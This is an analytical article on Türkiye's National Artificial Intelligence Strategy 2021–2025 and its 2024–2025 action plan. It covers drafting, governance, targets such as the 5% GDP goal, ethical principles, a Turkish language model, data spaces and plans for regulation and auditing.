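# Türkiye's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 and its 2024–2025 Action Plan

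## How the strategy was prepared and who was to run it

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 (in Turkish, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi*) was Türkiye's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. The Digital Transformation Office of the Turkish Presidency and the Ministry of Industry and Technology wrote it together, and the government published it in August 2021. It has six priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures, with numerical goals for the end of 2025. In July 2024 the government issued an updated list of 71 actions for the remaining period, and in August 2026 a new plan for 2026–2030 replaced the strategy. The Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), the full English edition, calls the strategy "exploratory" because it was the country's first and the technology was changing quickly.

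### The planning chain

Türkiye moved from a parliamentary to a presidential system in 2018 and abolished the post of prime minister. The president now heads the executive, appoints the vice president and ministers, and can reorganise the administration by decree. Daily Sabah (2019) dates the new system from 10 July 2018, when its first government took office. The Digital Transformation Office was created as part of this change. Ali Taha Koç, who headed the office at the time of writing, says in *Kamunun Dijitalleşmesinde Millî Teknoloji Hamlesi* that its purpose was to bring the coordination of the state's digital transformation into a single body.

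The Ministry of Industry and Technology ("the ministry"), which co-wrote the strategy, is an ordinary government department. TÜBİTAK, the state research council, falls under the ministry and funds much of the country's applied research. *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi ile Ülkemiz Yeni Bir Atılım Başlatmıştır* (Aydın and Müftüoğlu, 2021), written by two members of the Digital Transformation Office's staff, puts TÜBİTAK's support for AI over ten years at 1.7 billion lira in 2020 prices, across about 1,715 projects. Roughly three quarters of the money went to companies and the rest to universities.

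All three bodies had gained AI units shortly before the strategy appeared. A 2019 presidential decree gave the Digital Transformation Office a department for big data and AI, the country's first administrative unit to deal with AI. A 2020 decree added AI, big data and cyber security to the ministry's duties, and the ministry gained a General Directorate of National Technology to handle them. TÜBİTAK opened its Artificial Intelligence Institute the same year. The ministries of justice, health and defence had smaller units, as did the municipality of Gaziantep. The strategy therefore had to bring existing but scattered units under a common plan.

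The mandate for the strategy came from a series of documents, the highest of which is the five-year development plan. The president approves this plan and parliament ratifies it. The Eleventh, for 2019–2023, was the first under the presidential system. Ministries, public agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) helped draw it up, and 19,000 people answered online surveys, according to Daily Sabah's *5 year development plan submitted to Turkish parliament* (2019). Parliament received the plan on 8 July 2019. The Grand National Assembly of Turkey's *The Eleventh Development Plan (2019-2023)* (2019) gives 18 July as the date parliament approved it.

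The budget process starts one level below the development plan, with the Medium Term Programme, which looks three years ahead and sets spending ceilings for public bodies, according to an overview of Turkish policy by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). The Presidential Annual Programme then turns the development plan into numbered measures for the coming year and names the institutions responsible for each. A strategy for a single sector is often written to fulfil one of these measures.

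The Eleventh Development Plan lists AI among its "critical technology" areas, along with the Internet of Things, augmented reality, big data and sensor technologies. It calls for building up domestic production of these technologies, using them in priority sectors to raise productivity, preparing the workforce for them, and using them to improve public services. Expert commissions that worked on the plan went into more detail. The one on research and innovation wanted the law changed so that entrepreneurs could use government-held data, a demand that appears again in the strategy's chapters on data.

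Measure 473.1 of the Presidential Annual Programme for 2021 then assigned the Digital Transformation Office and the ministry to prepare a national AI strategy. The development plan behind the measure ended in 2023, so the strategy's last two years would have to fit a plan that had not yet been written.

Another AI document was being prepared at the same time. The president's Science, Technology and Innovation Policies Council had compared 27 technology areas for economic effect, social benefit and national security, and had ranked AI and machine learning, with big data, highest. It then wrote its own roadmap, Bilim, Teknoloji ve Yenilik Politikaları Kurulu's *Yapay Zekâ Teknoloji Yol Haritası* (2021), which is dated August 2021, like the strategy. On paper, the division between the two was reasonably sensible. The roadmap was meant to identify critical products and the research projects needed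 to develop them, while the strategy dealt with skills, data, regulation and institutions. Still, the government's AI priorities were spread across two documents.

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy also ties its aims to two slogans of the period. "Digital Turkey" stands for a country that competes internationally by using digital technology throughout the economy and the state, and by drawing value from data. The "National Technology Initiative" ("National Technology Move" in some official translations) groups policies for economic and technological independence, and its supporters present it as an objection to monopoly in science and technology. The strategy combines the two into a single aim of applying AI in every area of social and economic life and raising the domestic share in its development.

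These aims can conflict. A ministry that wants a working system quickly may do best to buy a foreign one, which serves the first slogan but not the second. The strategy has no general rule for such cases, though one of its goals for 2025 is to give locally developed applications priority in public procurement. The co-authors divide the work roughly along the lines of the slogans. The Digital Transformation Office handles the use of AI in government, and the ministry's National Technology directorate handles domestic capacity.

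### The consultation

By 2021 more than 60 countries had published AI strategies, including the United States, China and South Korea, which had done so as early as 2016. The Turkish drafters openly borrowed from existing strategies. They started from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, to which Türkiye is a party and which covers research, the digital ecosystem, regulation, experts, the labour market and international cooperation. They compared it with the headings common to European Union countries' strategies and with the World Economic Forum's guidance on writing AI strategies. They also used a 2020 report by the Turkish Informatics Association, which had recommended building an AI ecosystem with links to international systems and working on legal and ethical issues.

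They also studied how three international indices measure countries: the consultancy Oxford Insights' government readiness index, Stanford University's AI Index and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index. This is a slightly circular way to choose priorities, because the strategy also sets a goal for Türkiye's rank in AI indices. In the 2020 Oxford Insights index, Türkiye scored zero for "vision", which depends on whether a government has an AI strategy. Publishing one would raise that score whether or not the strategy was carried out.

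From this reading, the drafters identified six areas that AI policy affects, then rearranged them into the six priorities. They divided the area covering research, data and infrastructure in two, with research on its own, and merged the effects on jobs with the transformation of institutions.

The domestic consultation consisted of interviews, workshops and a company survey. The following counts come from the shorter English edition, also titled *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021).

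| Type of participant | Interviews | Two workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency and its affiliates | 7 | – |
| Ministries | 16 | – |
| Bodies affiliated to ministries | 13 | – |
| Public institutions, all kinds | – | 40 |
| Private sector | 38 | 38 |
| Universities and academia | 26 | 26 |
| NGOs | 3 | 4 |
| Experts from different disciplines | 103 | – |

The first six interview counts (everything except the experts) add up to 103, which is also the number of experts. This may be a coincidence, or the experts may be the people whom the drafters met at those institutions, in which case adding them to the total would count everyone twice. The Turkish original, Cumhurbaşkanlığı Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* (2021), has the same list and does not make clear which is true. The private-sector and university figures are the same for interviews and workshops, so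 the same organisations probably took part in both. A cautious estimate is that somewhat more than a hundred organisations were consulted.

Most participants came from the state or business, about a quarter from universities, and very few from NGOs. Trade unions are not listed separately, although one of the strategy's six priorities concerns AI's effect on work.

At the workshops in Ankara and in Gebze, an industrial town near Istanbul, participants listed the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI. Staff also joined ten other national workshops and studies, and exchanged views with international organisations and with experts from four countries that already had strategies. The drafters surveyed companies in technology parks and companies with research centres about their work on AI. Their account of the preparation does not give the number of companies that replied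 or the results, so it is hard to tell how much the survey influenced the strategy.

### The circular and its legal force

President Erdoğan put the strategy into effect with circular 2021/18, which he signed on 19 August 2021. The circular, Cumhurbaşkanlığı's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi (2021-2025)* (2021), appeared the next day in issue 31574 of the Official Gazette, the state's journal of legal acts. The Digital Transformation Office published the strategy itself on its website on 24 August, according to the law firm Moroğlu Arseven's *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy has been Published*. The launch event took place the same day at Bilişim Vadisi, a technology park in Gebze.

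In Turkish administrative law, a circular is an instruction from a higher authority to the offices beneath it, so issuing the strategy this way limited what it could achieve. The president can use a circular to tell ministries and their agencies to cooperate, send people to a committee or report on progress, and officials who ignore it answer to their superiors. A circular cannot change a statute, impose new duties on companies and citizens, or appropriate money, which requires the annual budget law. It also binds municipalities and universities less strongly, because they are separate legal persons that the central government supervises but does not command directly.

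Several of the 119 measures run into these limits. One would use tax reductions and grants to encourage employers to train staff in AI, but a new tax reduction needs a basis in law. Others depend on city governments adopting AI in their services. The circular could only start work on such measures, and completing them would require legislation, budget funds or a mayor's decision. The AI units in the Digital Transformation Office and the ministry had a stronger legal basis because they were created by presidential decrees, which can set up permanent departments with their own legal powers.

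### The two-layer design

The strategy only outlines its measures. Public institutions were to turn them into action plans with concrete tasks, and the governance chapter sets out who would make them do so. The English summary describes these arrangements as already "established", but the Turkish verb, *kurgulanmıştır*, is closer to "designed", and the whole chapter is in the future tense.

A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Steering Committee under the vice president, then Fuat Oktay, was to head the upper layer, which would steer the strategy. The head of the Digital Transformation Office and a deputy minister from the ministry would attend every meeting. Deputy ministers from other ministries, the president of the Council of Higher Education (which oversees universities) and other representatives would attend by invitation, depending on the agenda. The Digital Transformation Office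 and the ministry would jointly act as secretariat.

The committee would first decide which ministries had to write action plans, then make sure the plans fitted together and oversee their execution. In Daily Sabah's *Data infrastructure mobilization launched for Turkey's AI road map*, an official said each ministry was expected to draw up its own plan, with the vice president's committee above them all.

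An advisory group with members from business, universities and NGOs would follow the work and make suggestions to the committee. Each ministry that had to write an action plan would also have a coordination group, made up of representatives from the Digital Transformation Office, the ministry and other relevant public institutions. The ministry in charge could invite outsiders to join.

The lower layer was for technical and administrative work, and here the two co-authors each had a project to run:

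- The Digital Transformation Office would coordinate a "Public AI Ecosystem" for central and local government. It would keep an inventory of AI projects and specialists, support the projects with guides, and offer shared infrastructure according to how sensitive the data were.
- The ministry would coordinate "Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories" inside TÜBİTAK's Artificial Intelligence Institute, where companies and public bodies from one sector could define a problem, pool and label data, and build and test a solution together.

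Five working groups would serve both. One would cover infrastructure and platforms, another data management, a third staff and skills, a fourth legal and ethical questions, and a fifth trustworthy AI. Officials, academics, NGO representatives and specialists would sit on all five. The groups would mainly produce guides, including reference models for infrastructure and data governance, job descriptions for AI occupations, and a framework for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. A project management guide and a "maturity model", a scale for rating how ready an institution is to use AI, would support the projects.

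Some of the shared technical resources underlying the strategy already existed, such as the code libraries of the Türkiye Open Source Platform. Others were still planned, including an AI platform that public institutions could use as a service and the Public Data Space, a secure environment where they could combine and analyse their data.

The design's strength is that a vice president can settle disputes between ministries, which neither the Digital Transformation Office nor the ministry could do alone. Data sharing between institutions was bound to produce such disputes. The weakness is that the Office and the ministry wrote the strategy, ran the committee's secretariat, coordinated the working groups and led the two main projects, so most of what the vice president learned about progress would come from the people responsible for it. The advisory group was the only body with both outside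 members and a monitoring role, and it could only make suggestions.

The governance chapter also contains no budget and no timetable for the committee's meetings, although the working groups were to prepare an evaluation report for each meeting and the ministries could not begin their action plans until the committee had chosen them.

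## What the strategy promised for 2025

The strategy's executive summary ends with seven headline targets for 2025. The long English edition from the Digital Transformation Office of the Presidency also describes the state of AI in Türkiye around 2020. The table lists each target beside the closest baseline in that description.

| Headline target for 2025 | Starting point in the strategy |
|---|---|
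| AI's contribution to GDP rises to 5% | None |
| 50,000 people work in AI | None |
| 1,000 people work in AI in central and local government | None, but about 10,000 public IT staff of all kinds |
| 10,000 people hold graduate-level diplomas in AI | None, but 15 graduate programmes in AI and 29 in related fields |
| Public procurement gives priority to locally developed AI | None, and the target has no number |
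| Türkiye takes an active part in international rules on trustworthy AI and cross-border data | None, and the target has no number |
| Türkiye ranks in the top 20 in international AI indices | 67th of 172 countries in one index, 41st of 54 in another |

The six priorities have their own goals, 34 in total in the Turkish text from the Presidency (Cumhurbaşkanlığı). Several of these goals repeat headline targets. The GDP and ranking targets appear only in the summary, so neither is assigned to a single priority.

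### The six priorities

The 24 objectives and 119 measures fall unevenly across the priorities.

| Priority | Objectives | Measures | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI experts and employment | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| 2. Research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 4 | 22 | 6 |
| 3. Data and technical infrastructure | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 4. Regulation and social adaptation | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| 5. International cooperation | 3 | 11 | 3 |
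| 6. Transformation of institutions and the workforce | 5 | 30 | 10 |

The first priority is to train AI experts and find them jobs. Its objectives cover expert employment, university capacity, student numbers, and lessons in algorithmic thinking and coding for schoolchildren. Typical measures include setting national occupational standards for AI work, giving thesis grants to doctoral students, and employing skilled foreigners and migrants. Besides the headline targets for jobs and diplomas, the goals are 5,000 academics working in AI and at least 1,000 graduate theses. Türkiye had 1,218 academics in AI, computer vision or machine learning when the strategy was being drafted, so reaching 5,000 in five years would take growth of about 33% a year. Only four universities offered undergraduate degrees in AI at that time, and the first of these programs began in 2018.

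The second priority concerns research and new companies. AI was to receive at least 15% of the country's research and development spending, and the number of AI start-ups was to reach 1,000. A commercial database listed 205 in 2020, nearly three quarters of them in Istanbul, so reaching the target would have required growth of about 37% a year. The measures include public grants for venture capital funds that invest in AI, a programme to find potential "Turcorns", the Turkish name for start-ups worth a billion dollars, and a competition to produce at least one global brand in Turkish language processing. Language processing was a good choice of field, although the strategy mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, only in a historical timeline at the back.

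Data and computing power come third. The objectives are shared access to high-performance computers, a system for sharing data securely, open-source software libraries, and wider publication of open data. New regulations would settle which institutions may share data and who is responsible for it. The targets are at least 50 institutions in the Public Data Space, ten sector-specific cloud platforms, 200 public bodies and companies with access to shared high-performance computing, and 1,000 datasets on the Open Data Portal. The portal was still in testing in 2021, with only a draft circular as its legal basis. Türkiye had a better start on computing, having joined the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC in 2019 and gained direct access to the MareNostrum 5 machine in Barcelona through a joint bid with Spain, Portugal and Croatia.

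The fourth priority is "Regulating to Accelerate Socioeconomic Adaptation". Its measures include legislation for a regulatory sandbox, training for judges and other court staff on liability and intellectual property, and guides for auditing algorithms. None commits the government to a general AI law. The closest is a promise to track international regulation and suggest ways to comply with it. The European Commission had already published its draft AI regulation, which the strategy mentions, so waiting to see what the EU adopted was defensible. The goals are modest: 20 start-ups in the sandbox, ten research projects on AI and society, yearly studies of brain drain and of education and the workforce, and online information for a million people a year.

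International cooperation, the fifth priority, has the fewest measures. One is to join Data Free Flow with Trust, an initiative that Japan led at the G20 in 2019 to let data cross borders safely. Others encourage Turkish experts to work in international bodies and Turkish organisations to join EU programmes. The main goal in the Turkish edition is to take part in at least 100 cross-border projects, but the long English edition has "project calls" instead, which is a much weaker promise. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020, there were already 358 AI applications with Turkish participation, but only 27 projects brought funding to Turkish partners, 14 million euros in total.

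The sixth priority is the largest and most varied, covering AI in government, TÜBİTAK's Artificial Intelligence Institute, the sectoral laboratories and the effect of AI on workers. The goals include at least 40 projects in the Public AI Ecosystem and 100 in the laboratories, 250 municipalities using AI in smart-city services, and awareness training for 50,000 public employees. At least 100 applications were to carry the Trustworthy AI Seal, meant to encourage developers to follow official reference models. The measures for workers are retraining and job placement for people whose job prospects AI reduces, and talks between employers' and workers' organisations. None of the goals tracks how many people lose work to AI or find new work after retraining.

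### Values and principles

A separate chapter sets out four values and eight principles that should guide AI systems from design to retirement. The values are respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The principles are more practical:

- **Proportionality:** a system should serve a legitimate aim, with a risk analysis and steps to prevent harm.
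- **Safety and security:** systems should be robust, and their operators should keep assessing the risks.
- **Fairness:** decisions should not discriminate, and the benefits should reach disadvantaged groups.
- **Privacy:** auditors should always be able to trace where personal data came from and how decisions made with them affect people.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people may learn that an algorithm lay behind a decision and ask for an explanation in plain language.
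- **Responsibility and accountability:** the people and organisations behind a system answer for how it works.
- **Data sovereignty:** data should circulate securely, within international rules and the sovereign rights of the parties.
- **Multi-stakeholder governance:** companies, researchers, NGOs, the media and others should have a part in governing AI.

Most of this comes from UNESCO. The headings of the four values and seven of the eight principles closely match those in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, three months after the strategy came out, so the Turkish drafters presumably worked from a draft. The OECD's influence is clearest in the annex, which defines "trustworthy AI" by listing the five principles in the OECD's 2019 recommendation: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values,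 transparency, robustness and accountability. The annex also defines "responsible AI", using the ten principles of the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian text of 2018.

The strategy's differences from UNESCO's recommendation matter more than what it borrows. The strategy makes data sovereignty a separate principle, in keeping with the National Technology Initiative, while UNESCO treats it as part of governance. This is somewhat at odds with the plan to join an initiative for the free flow of data. Human oversight, a full principle in the UNESCO text, is only mentioned in a phrase under accountability. UNESCO's final recommendation also rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Turkish principle of proportionality does not, though the version the drafters used may not have done so either. Under the strategy, AI should comply with "national ethical values" as well as human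 rights, but the strategy does not define these values or explain what should happen if they conflict with a right.

The principles also leave nearly all the practical work for later. The right to an explanation is the best example. It is worded as a legal right and covers both public bodies and companies, but it comes with no deadline for an answer, no authority to hear complaints and no penalty. A strategy put into force by a presidential circular could not supply these. The strategy relied on guides to turn the principles into practice, and its fourth priority provides for several: a framework for assessing how far developers apply the principles, tools for auditing trustworthy AI, and guides to algorithmic accountability. Guides can help an institution that wants to behave well, but until a law backed the principles, they would make little difference to a person refused a loan or a benefit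 by an algorithm.

### What the targets count

Many of the lower-level goals are easy to check because they are counts of things that the government or its partners would create. TÜBİTAK can count the projects in its laboratories, and whoever awards the Trustworthy AI Seal can count the seals. But these goals mostly measure activity. Training 50,000 officials, for example, might not change how any office works. The goal that 250 municipalities use AI "actively" is harder to check, because the strategy sets no threshold for active use.

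The jobs target is much harder to check. The strategy says that reliable figures on AI employment were unavailable because no occupational classification for it existed, and that other countries had the same problem. The annex defines "AI expert", "AI practitioner" and "AI researcher", but not employment in AI. Its definition of the "AI domain" is very broad, covering AI technologies, the systems that use them, and all the activities of the parties in the AI ecosystem, which includes those who provide its financial, legal and administrative framework. Under this definition, an accountant at an AI company would count as working in AI.

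How ambitious the target was depends on how AI employment is defined. The strategy puts worldwide AI employment at nearly 250,000 in 2019, which implies a strict definition, and the Turkish target equals a fifth of that total. Under a loose definition, the target may have been easy to meet. The strategy also reports that about 480,000 people in Türkiye already worked in information and communication technology occupations in 2020, and the target would be met if one in ten of them did some work with AI.

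The Turkish text also describes the public-sector target of 1,000 people inconsistently. They are "AI experts" under the first priority, but people employed in AI in the summary and under the sixth priority. Counting only "AI experts" would exclude staff who only adapt finished applications to their institution's needs.

The English wording of the diploma target is inconsistent. In the long edition, the number rises "to" 10,000 in the summary but "by" 10,000 under the first priority, where the shorter edition from the Digital Transformation Office of the Presidency has "to". The Turkish verb shows that "to" is correct. It is unclear whether the figure covers everyone who holds such a diploma or only those who graduate during the strategy period. The figure also fits poorly with the goal of 1,000 theses. That goal is a minimum, and some Turkish master's degrees require no thesis, but a tenfold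 gap suggests that nobody worked the two numbers out together.

Even the ranking target, the one with a baseline, depends on which index is used. Türkiye was in the upper half of the Oxford Insights index but in roughly the bottom quarter of Tortoise Media's. The strategy also seems to misread the Tortoise index. It says the country did better in infrastructure, commercial organisations and development, for which its chart shows 48, 43 and 42. If those are ranks, as they appear to be, these were its three weakest areas.

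### Five per cent of GDP

The GDP target is the most ambitious of the seven and the least clear. The strategy does not define "the contribution of AI", estimate its size in 2021 or give a method for calculating it. Official statistics alone would not be enough to measure it, because the strategy defines the information and communication technology sector by a list of codes from the European classification of industries, and none of those codes is for AI.

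Türkiye's GDP in 2025 was roughly 1.6 trillion dollars, so the target of a 5% contribution to GDP comes to about 80 billion dollars. An error of 100 billion dollars in the GDP figure would change the target by only 5 billion, so the exact size of the economy matters much less than the meaning of "contribution".

In the narrowest sense, the contribution is the AI sector's own value added, meaning what AI companies and teams produce minus what they buy from others. That is incompatible with the jobs target. For 50,000 people to produce 80 billion dollars a year, they would have to average 1.6 million dollars each. Türkiye has more than 30 million workers, so less than 0.2% of them would be producing 5% of the country's output, at least thirty times as much per person as the average worker. According to the strategy's survey of other countries, China was aiming for a core AI industry worth 140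 billion dollars by 2030. Türkiye's would have had to be more than half that size five years earlier.

A much looser meaning would count the full value of every product that contains some AI. The annex's definition of an "AI application" is close to this, because it includes existing products and services that a company has enriched with AI. A bank that adds automatic fraud detection to its accounts could then report a large part of its business as AI. If enough companies did this, the country could pass 5% with very little new production. China's planners dealt with the problem by setting two goals, one for the core AI industry and another, ten times larger, for the AI industry as a whole. The Turkish strategy describes both goals but does not make the same distinction in its own.

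The third meaning is a gain in productivity across the economy, measured as the difference between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without AI. If AI accounts for $80 billion of a $1.6 trillion GDP, the economy would have produced $1.52 trillion without it, so AI raised output by about 5.3%. The gain would have to be larger among companies that used AI. If those companies produced a quarter of GDP, AI would have to account for a fifth of their output.

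This is probably the intended meaning. The strategy cites forecasts by the consultancies PwC and McKinsey that AI would add 13 to 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and it attributes the gain to automation, a more capable workforce and better products. This meaning is also the most useful, since AI policy is presumably meant to make the whole country more productive. But nobody can observe the Turkish economy without AI, so economists have to model it, and the result depends on their assumptions about how many companies use AI, how much it helps them and what they would have done otherwise. Without an agreed method from the start, a government could commission several estimates and choose the one that reached 5%, and its opponents could choose one that fell short.

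### The case for an exploratory strategy

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 argues in its executive summary that AI was certain to transform the economy and society, but that nobody knew how it would interact with existing institutions, or how fast. A long-term strategy therefore had to build an ecosystem that experiments, learns and keeps updating itself. Türkiye needed to move quickly enough to take its opportunities while taking care to avoid major mistakes. Other governments had already revised their strategies for similar reasons, and the Turkish strategy and its guides would be "living" references.

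This is a convincing defence of broad measures. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months after the strategy appeared, and a detailed list of technologies to support would have become outdated. It also made sense to leave the concrete tasks to action plans, which are easier to change than a national strategy.

The argument is weaker for the targets. If nobody knows how fast AI will spread, the natural course is to set a range, or to measure first and set the target afterwards. The strategy does provide for measurement, including a count of the existing AI workforce and a forecast of needs, occupational definitions, new AI questions in the Official Statistics Programme, and annual reports on the use of AI in companies and public bodies. This work was worth doing, but it was planned for the same years in which the country was supposed to be reaching the targets, so the strategy set its figure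 of 50,000 jobs before anyone knew how many AI jobs there were.

An experimental strategy needs good measurement more than an ordinary one does, because without it nobody can tell which experiments to continue. The strategy's steps were to be adjusted along the way as needs were reviewed, but it set no date for revisiting its targets once better statistics existed.

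## The 2024–2025 action plan

Public institutions worked from a first action plan until the government updated it in July 2024. In February 2025, Yusuf Tancan, acting head of the Digital Transformation Office, told a parliamentary commission on AI that the institutions had completed 60% of the first plan (commission minutes, Turkish parliament (TBMM), *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025).

### The first action plan

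Tancan credited the first plan with more university programmes in AI, new scholarships and internships, wider access to high-performance computing and clearer rules on data privacy. He did not list the completed actions or say how many actions the plan had contained. Selman Özboyacı, a member of parliament (MP), asked whether the actions the government had cancelled were part of the unfinished 40%. Tancan replied that some were and some were not, and that others had moved into the new plan in a slightly revised form. Jülide Sarıeroğlu, another MP, asked which areas had fallen out of date. Furkan Civelek, a department head at the Office, answered that its reports showed very good results for the Ministry of National Education, but he did not name any unfinished action.

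Without a list, nobody outside the government can tell how the Office treated cancelled actions, which affects the percentage. If institutions complete 54 of a plan's 100 actions and the government cancels ten, the completion rate is 54% when the cancelled actions are counted and 60% when they are not. Civelek said the Office had dropped some actions after institutions had made progress on them, because new technology had made them pointless or because leaving them out would do little harm. Dropping such actions is sensible, but it should not raise the completion rate.

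The plan's intended length is also unclear. Tancan said it covered 2021–2024, while other accounts of the update give 2021–2025. If it was due to end at the end of 2025, about two thirds of its time had passed by July 2024, so 60% was only slightly behind schedule. If it was due to end in 2024, a large part of it was late.

Officials had reported even less in January 2023, when Ali Taha Koç, then head of the Office, addressed parliament's industry committee. According to the minutes, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2023), he repeated the targets for 2025 and described individual projects but gave no completion rate. One project was a system, developed with Gazi University, that flags abnormal brain scans in five to ten seconds and was in use in Ankara, Bursa and Erzincan.

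### Why the government updated it

Koç showed the committee a deepfake of the mathematician Cahit Arf speaking from the ten-lira note, but his presentation did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. Two years later, Tancan cited ChatGPT as the main reason for the update. He said that it had not existed when the Office prepared the first plan and that its arrival had changed how people saw the field.

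The Steering Committee made the decision, according to Güneş and Akdağ (2024), writing for the consultancy CottGroup. The committee had met four times by February 2025, about once every ten months since the strategy appeared. That is infrequent for a body meant to correct the plan as technology changed.

The other reason was the Twelfth Development Plan, for 2024–2028, which had replaced the plan behind the original strategy. A document on the website of MİT, the national intelligence service, attributes the update to recent developments in AI and the country's needs, and describes it as in line with the Twelfth Plan. The action plan barely explains this connection. Its table has no column for the development plan's policies, so readers cannot match an action to the policy behind it, whereas they could match the original strategy to its measure in the Presidential Annual Programme.

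### The 71 actions

AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024), an unofficial English translation in an online archive of AI laws and policies, dates the plan to 24 July 2024. The plan keeps the strategy's six priorities. The table below compares its actions with the 2021 measures and shows which institution leads, alone or jointly, the most actions under each priority.

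| Priority | Measures, 2021 | Actions, 2024 | Most frequent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI experts and employment | 25 | 20 | Ministry of National Education (10) |
| 2. Research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 22 | 11 | Ministry of Industry and Technology (6) |
| 3. Data and technical infrastructure | 14 | 4 | TÜBİTAK (3) |
| 4. Regulation and social adaptation | 17 | 11 | TÜBİTAK (4) |
| 5. International cooperation | 11 | 6 | Digital Transformation Office (4) |
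| 6. Transformation of institutions and the workforce | 30 | 19 | TÜBİTAK (5) |

The share devoted to data and infrastructure fell the most, from 12% of the strategy's measures to 6% of the plan's actions, although officials described both as the main obstacles to AI in Türkiye. Counting actions exaggerates the change, since one action on computing could cost more than all twenty on skills.

Half of the skills actions concern schools, scholarships and teachers. The Ministry of National Education was to write an AI curriculum for secondary schools and another for vocational schools, train teachers, and send more graduate students abroad on state scholarships. The Council of Higher Education was to open AI programmes and add AI to degrees in other subjects. The plan also included a "TechVisa" programme for foreign specialists. Most of these actions could produce graduates only after the strategy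 had ended.

Under the second priority, the plan would support small companies in buying AI products developed in Türkiye and offer global technology companies a special arrangement for doing AI research there. The patent office was to write a guide to intellectual property in AI-generated content. The international actions included student exchanges and contact with Turkish experts abroad. The actions on institutions and the workforce included new calls for public-sector AI projects, as well as courses for people whose job prospects AI reduces.

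### A Turkish language model and the resources for it

Action 2.2 commits the ministry and TÜBİTAK to developing a Turkish large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language. It also commits them to setting up a Turkish Large Language Model Community, through which volunteers and others in the AI ecosystem can contribute. Tancan told the TBMM commission that such models would reduce dependence on foreign technology, run on the country's own systems and give Turkish a stronger place in global competition. Ayyüce Türkeş Taş, an MP, said her family has Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in almost every room but has to speak English to it.

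Under action 2.1, the same two institutions would create an expert committee to set technical and ethical standards for Turkish generative models. The supporting institutions include the Turkish Language Association, the Turkish Historical Society and the state manuscripts institution. Their inclusion suggests that the standards were meant to cover language and culture as well as safety. These institutions may also have useful training texts. Another action is to seek training data from the Turkic republics and promote the finished model there, but it does not specify which languages the model should cover. Azerbaijani is close to Turkish, but Kazakh and Kyrgyz are much less so.

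Action 2.2 sets no size or performance standard for the model and does not require developers to train it from scratch. A small model adapted from a foreign one would satisfy the action, though it would do much less for technological independence.

Training a large model takes many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Under Action 3.1, the transport ministry and TÜBİTAK are to analyse the country's needs and then build enough GPU capacity to make Türkiye a "global player". Civelek told the commission that an equipment cabinet in a typical Turkish data centre uses five or six kilowatts of power, whereas AI cabinets use 30 or even 100. He said an AI data centre costs billions of dollars and that neither Türkiye nor its neighbours could build one alone. His colleague Şeyma Özcan added that Nvidia's chips were so scarce that even buyers with enough money could not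 get them for the following year. With no budget and about 17 months to run, the action could produce the needs analysis and some new machines, but hardly enough capacity to make Türkiye a global player.

Action 3.2 begins with an inventory of the data that public institutions hold and then creates a Central Public Data Space. Tancan said the Office had adapted the idea from the European Union's "data spaces". Authorised users could, for example, combine records from the agriculture ministry, the weather service and the state water authority to study farm production. The action is also meant to give access to researchers and technology developers, which is harder to arrange. Ednan Arslan, an MP, asked whether a company that wanted to build an artificial pancreas could get data from public hospitals, and on what criteria. Civelek answered that there was no clear rule yet, but that the Office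 was preparing a national data strategy and legislation would follow. Action 3.4, on better rules for data governance, would therefore have to succeed before companies could benefit much from Action 3.2.

### Regulation, audits and certificates

Action 4.1 is the plan's biggest step beyond the 2021 strategy, which promised only to follow international rules. It calls for national regulation on developing AI systems, putting them on the market and using them, in line with international norms. The ministry, the Digital Transformation Office and the trade ministry share responsibility for it.

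"International norms" meant mainly the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force a week after the plan appeared. The EU is Türkiye's main trading partner, and Turkish companies would need to meet its rules to sell AI products there. Officials also had in mind the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators spent a year on whether the convention should cover private companies as fully as public bodies. Özcan, who took part in the negotiations, said that Türkiye and the EU wanted it to, and that the United States, the United Kingdom and others resisted.

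The Turkish word for regulation in 4.1, *düzenleme*, can mean either an act of parliament or a lower-level rule, so a ministerial regulation alone could fulfil the action. Mondaq's *2024-2025 Action Plan for the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an English summary on a legal news site, translates it as "national legislation", which is a stronger promise. Tancan told MPs that some officials wanted to start with ministerial regulations because they were quicker. His Office thought the subject needed a law, but accepted this provided that one followed without delay.

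Four other actions provide the means of checking AI systems:

- **4.6:** TÜBİTAK develops tools for auditing trustworthy AI.
- **4.7:** TÜBİTAK prepares audit guides on "algorithmic accountability", covering an AI system's whole life cycle, and arranges technical audits.
- **6.2:** The Digital Transformation Office and the Turkish Standards Institute start a certification programme for AI risk management, so that assessors can judge products by the risk they pose.
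- **6.3:** The Standards Institute and TÜBİTAK create the Trustworthy AI Seal for applications that pass an audit and comply with the law.

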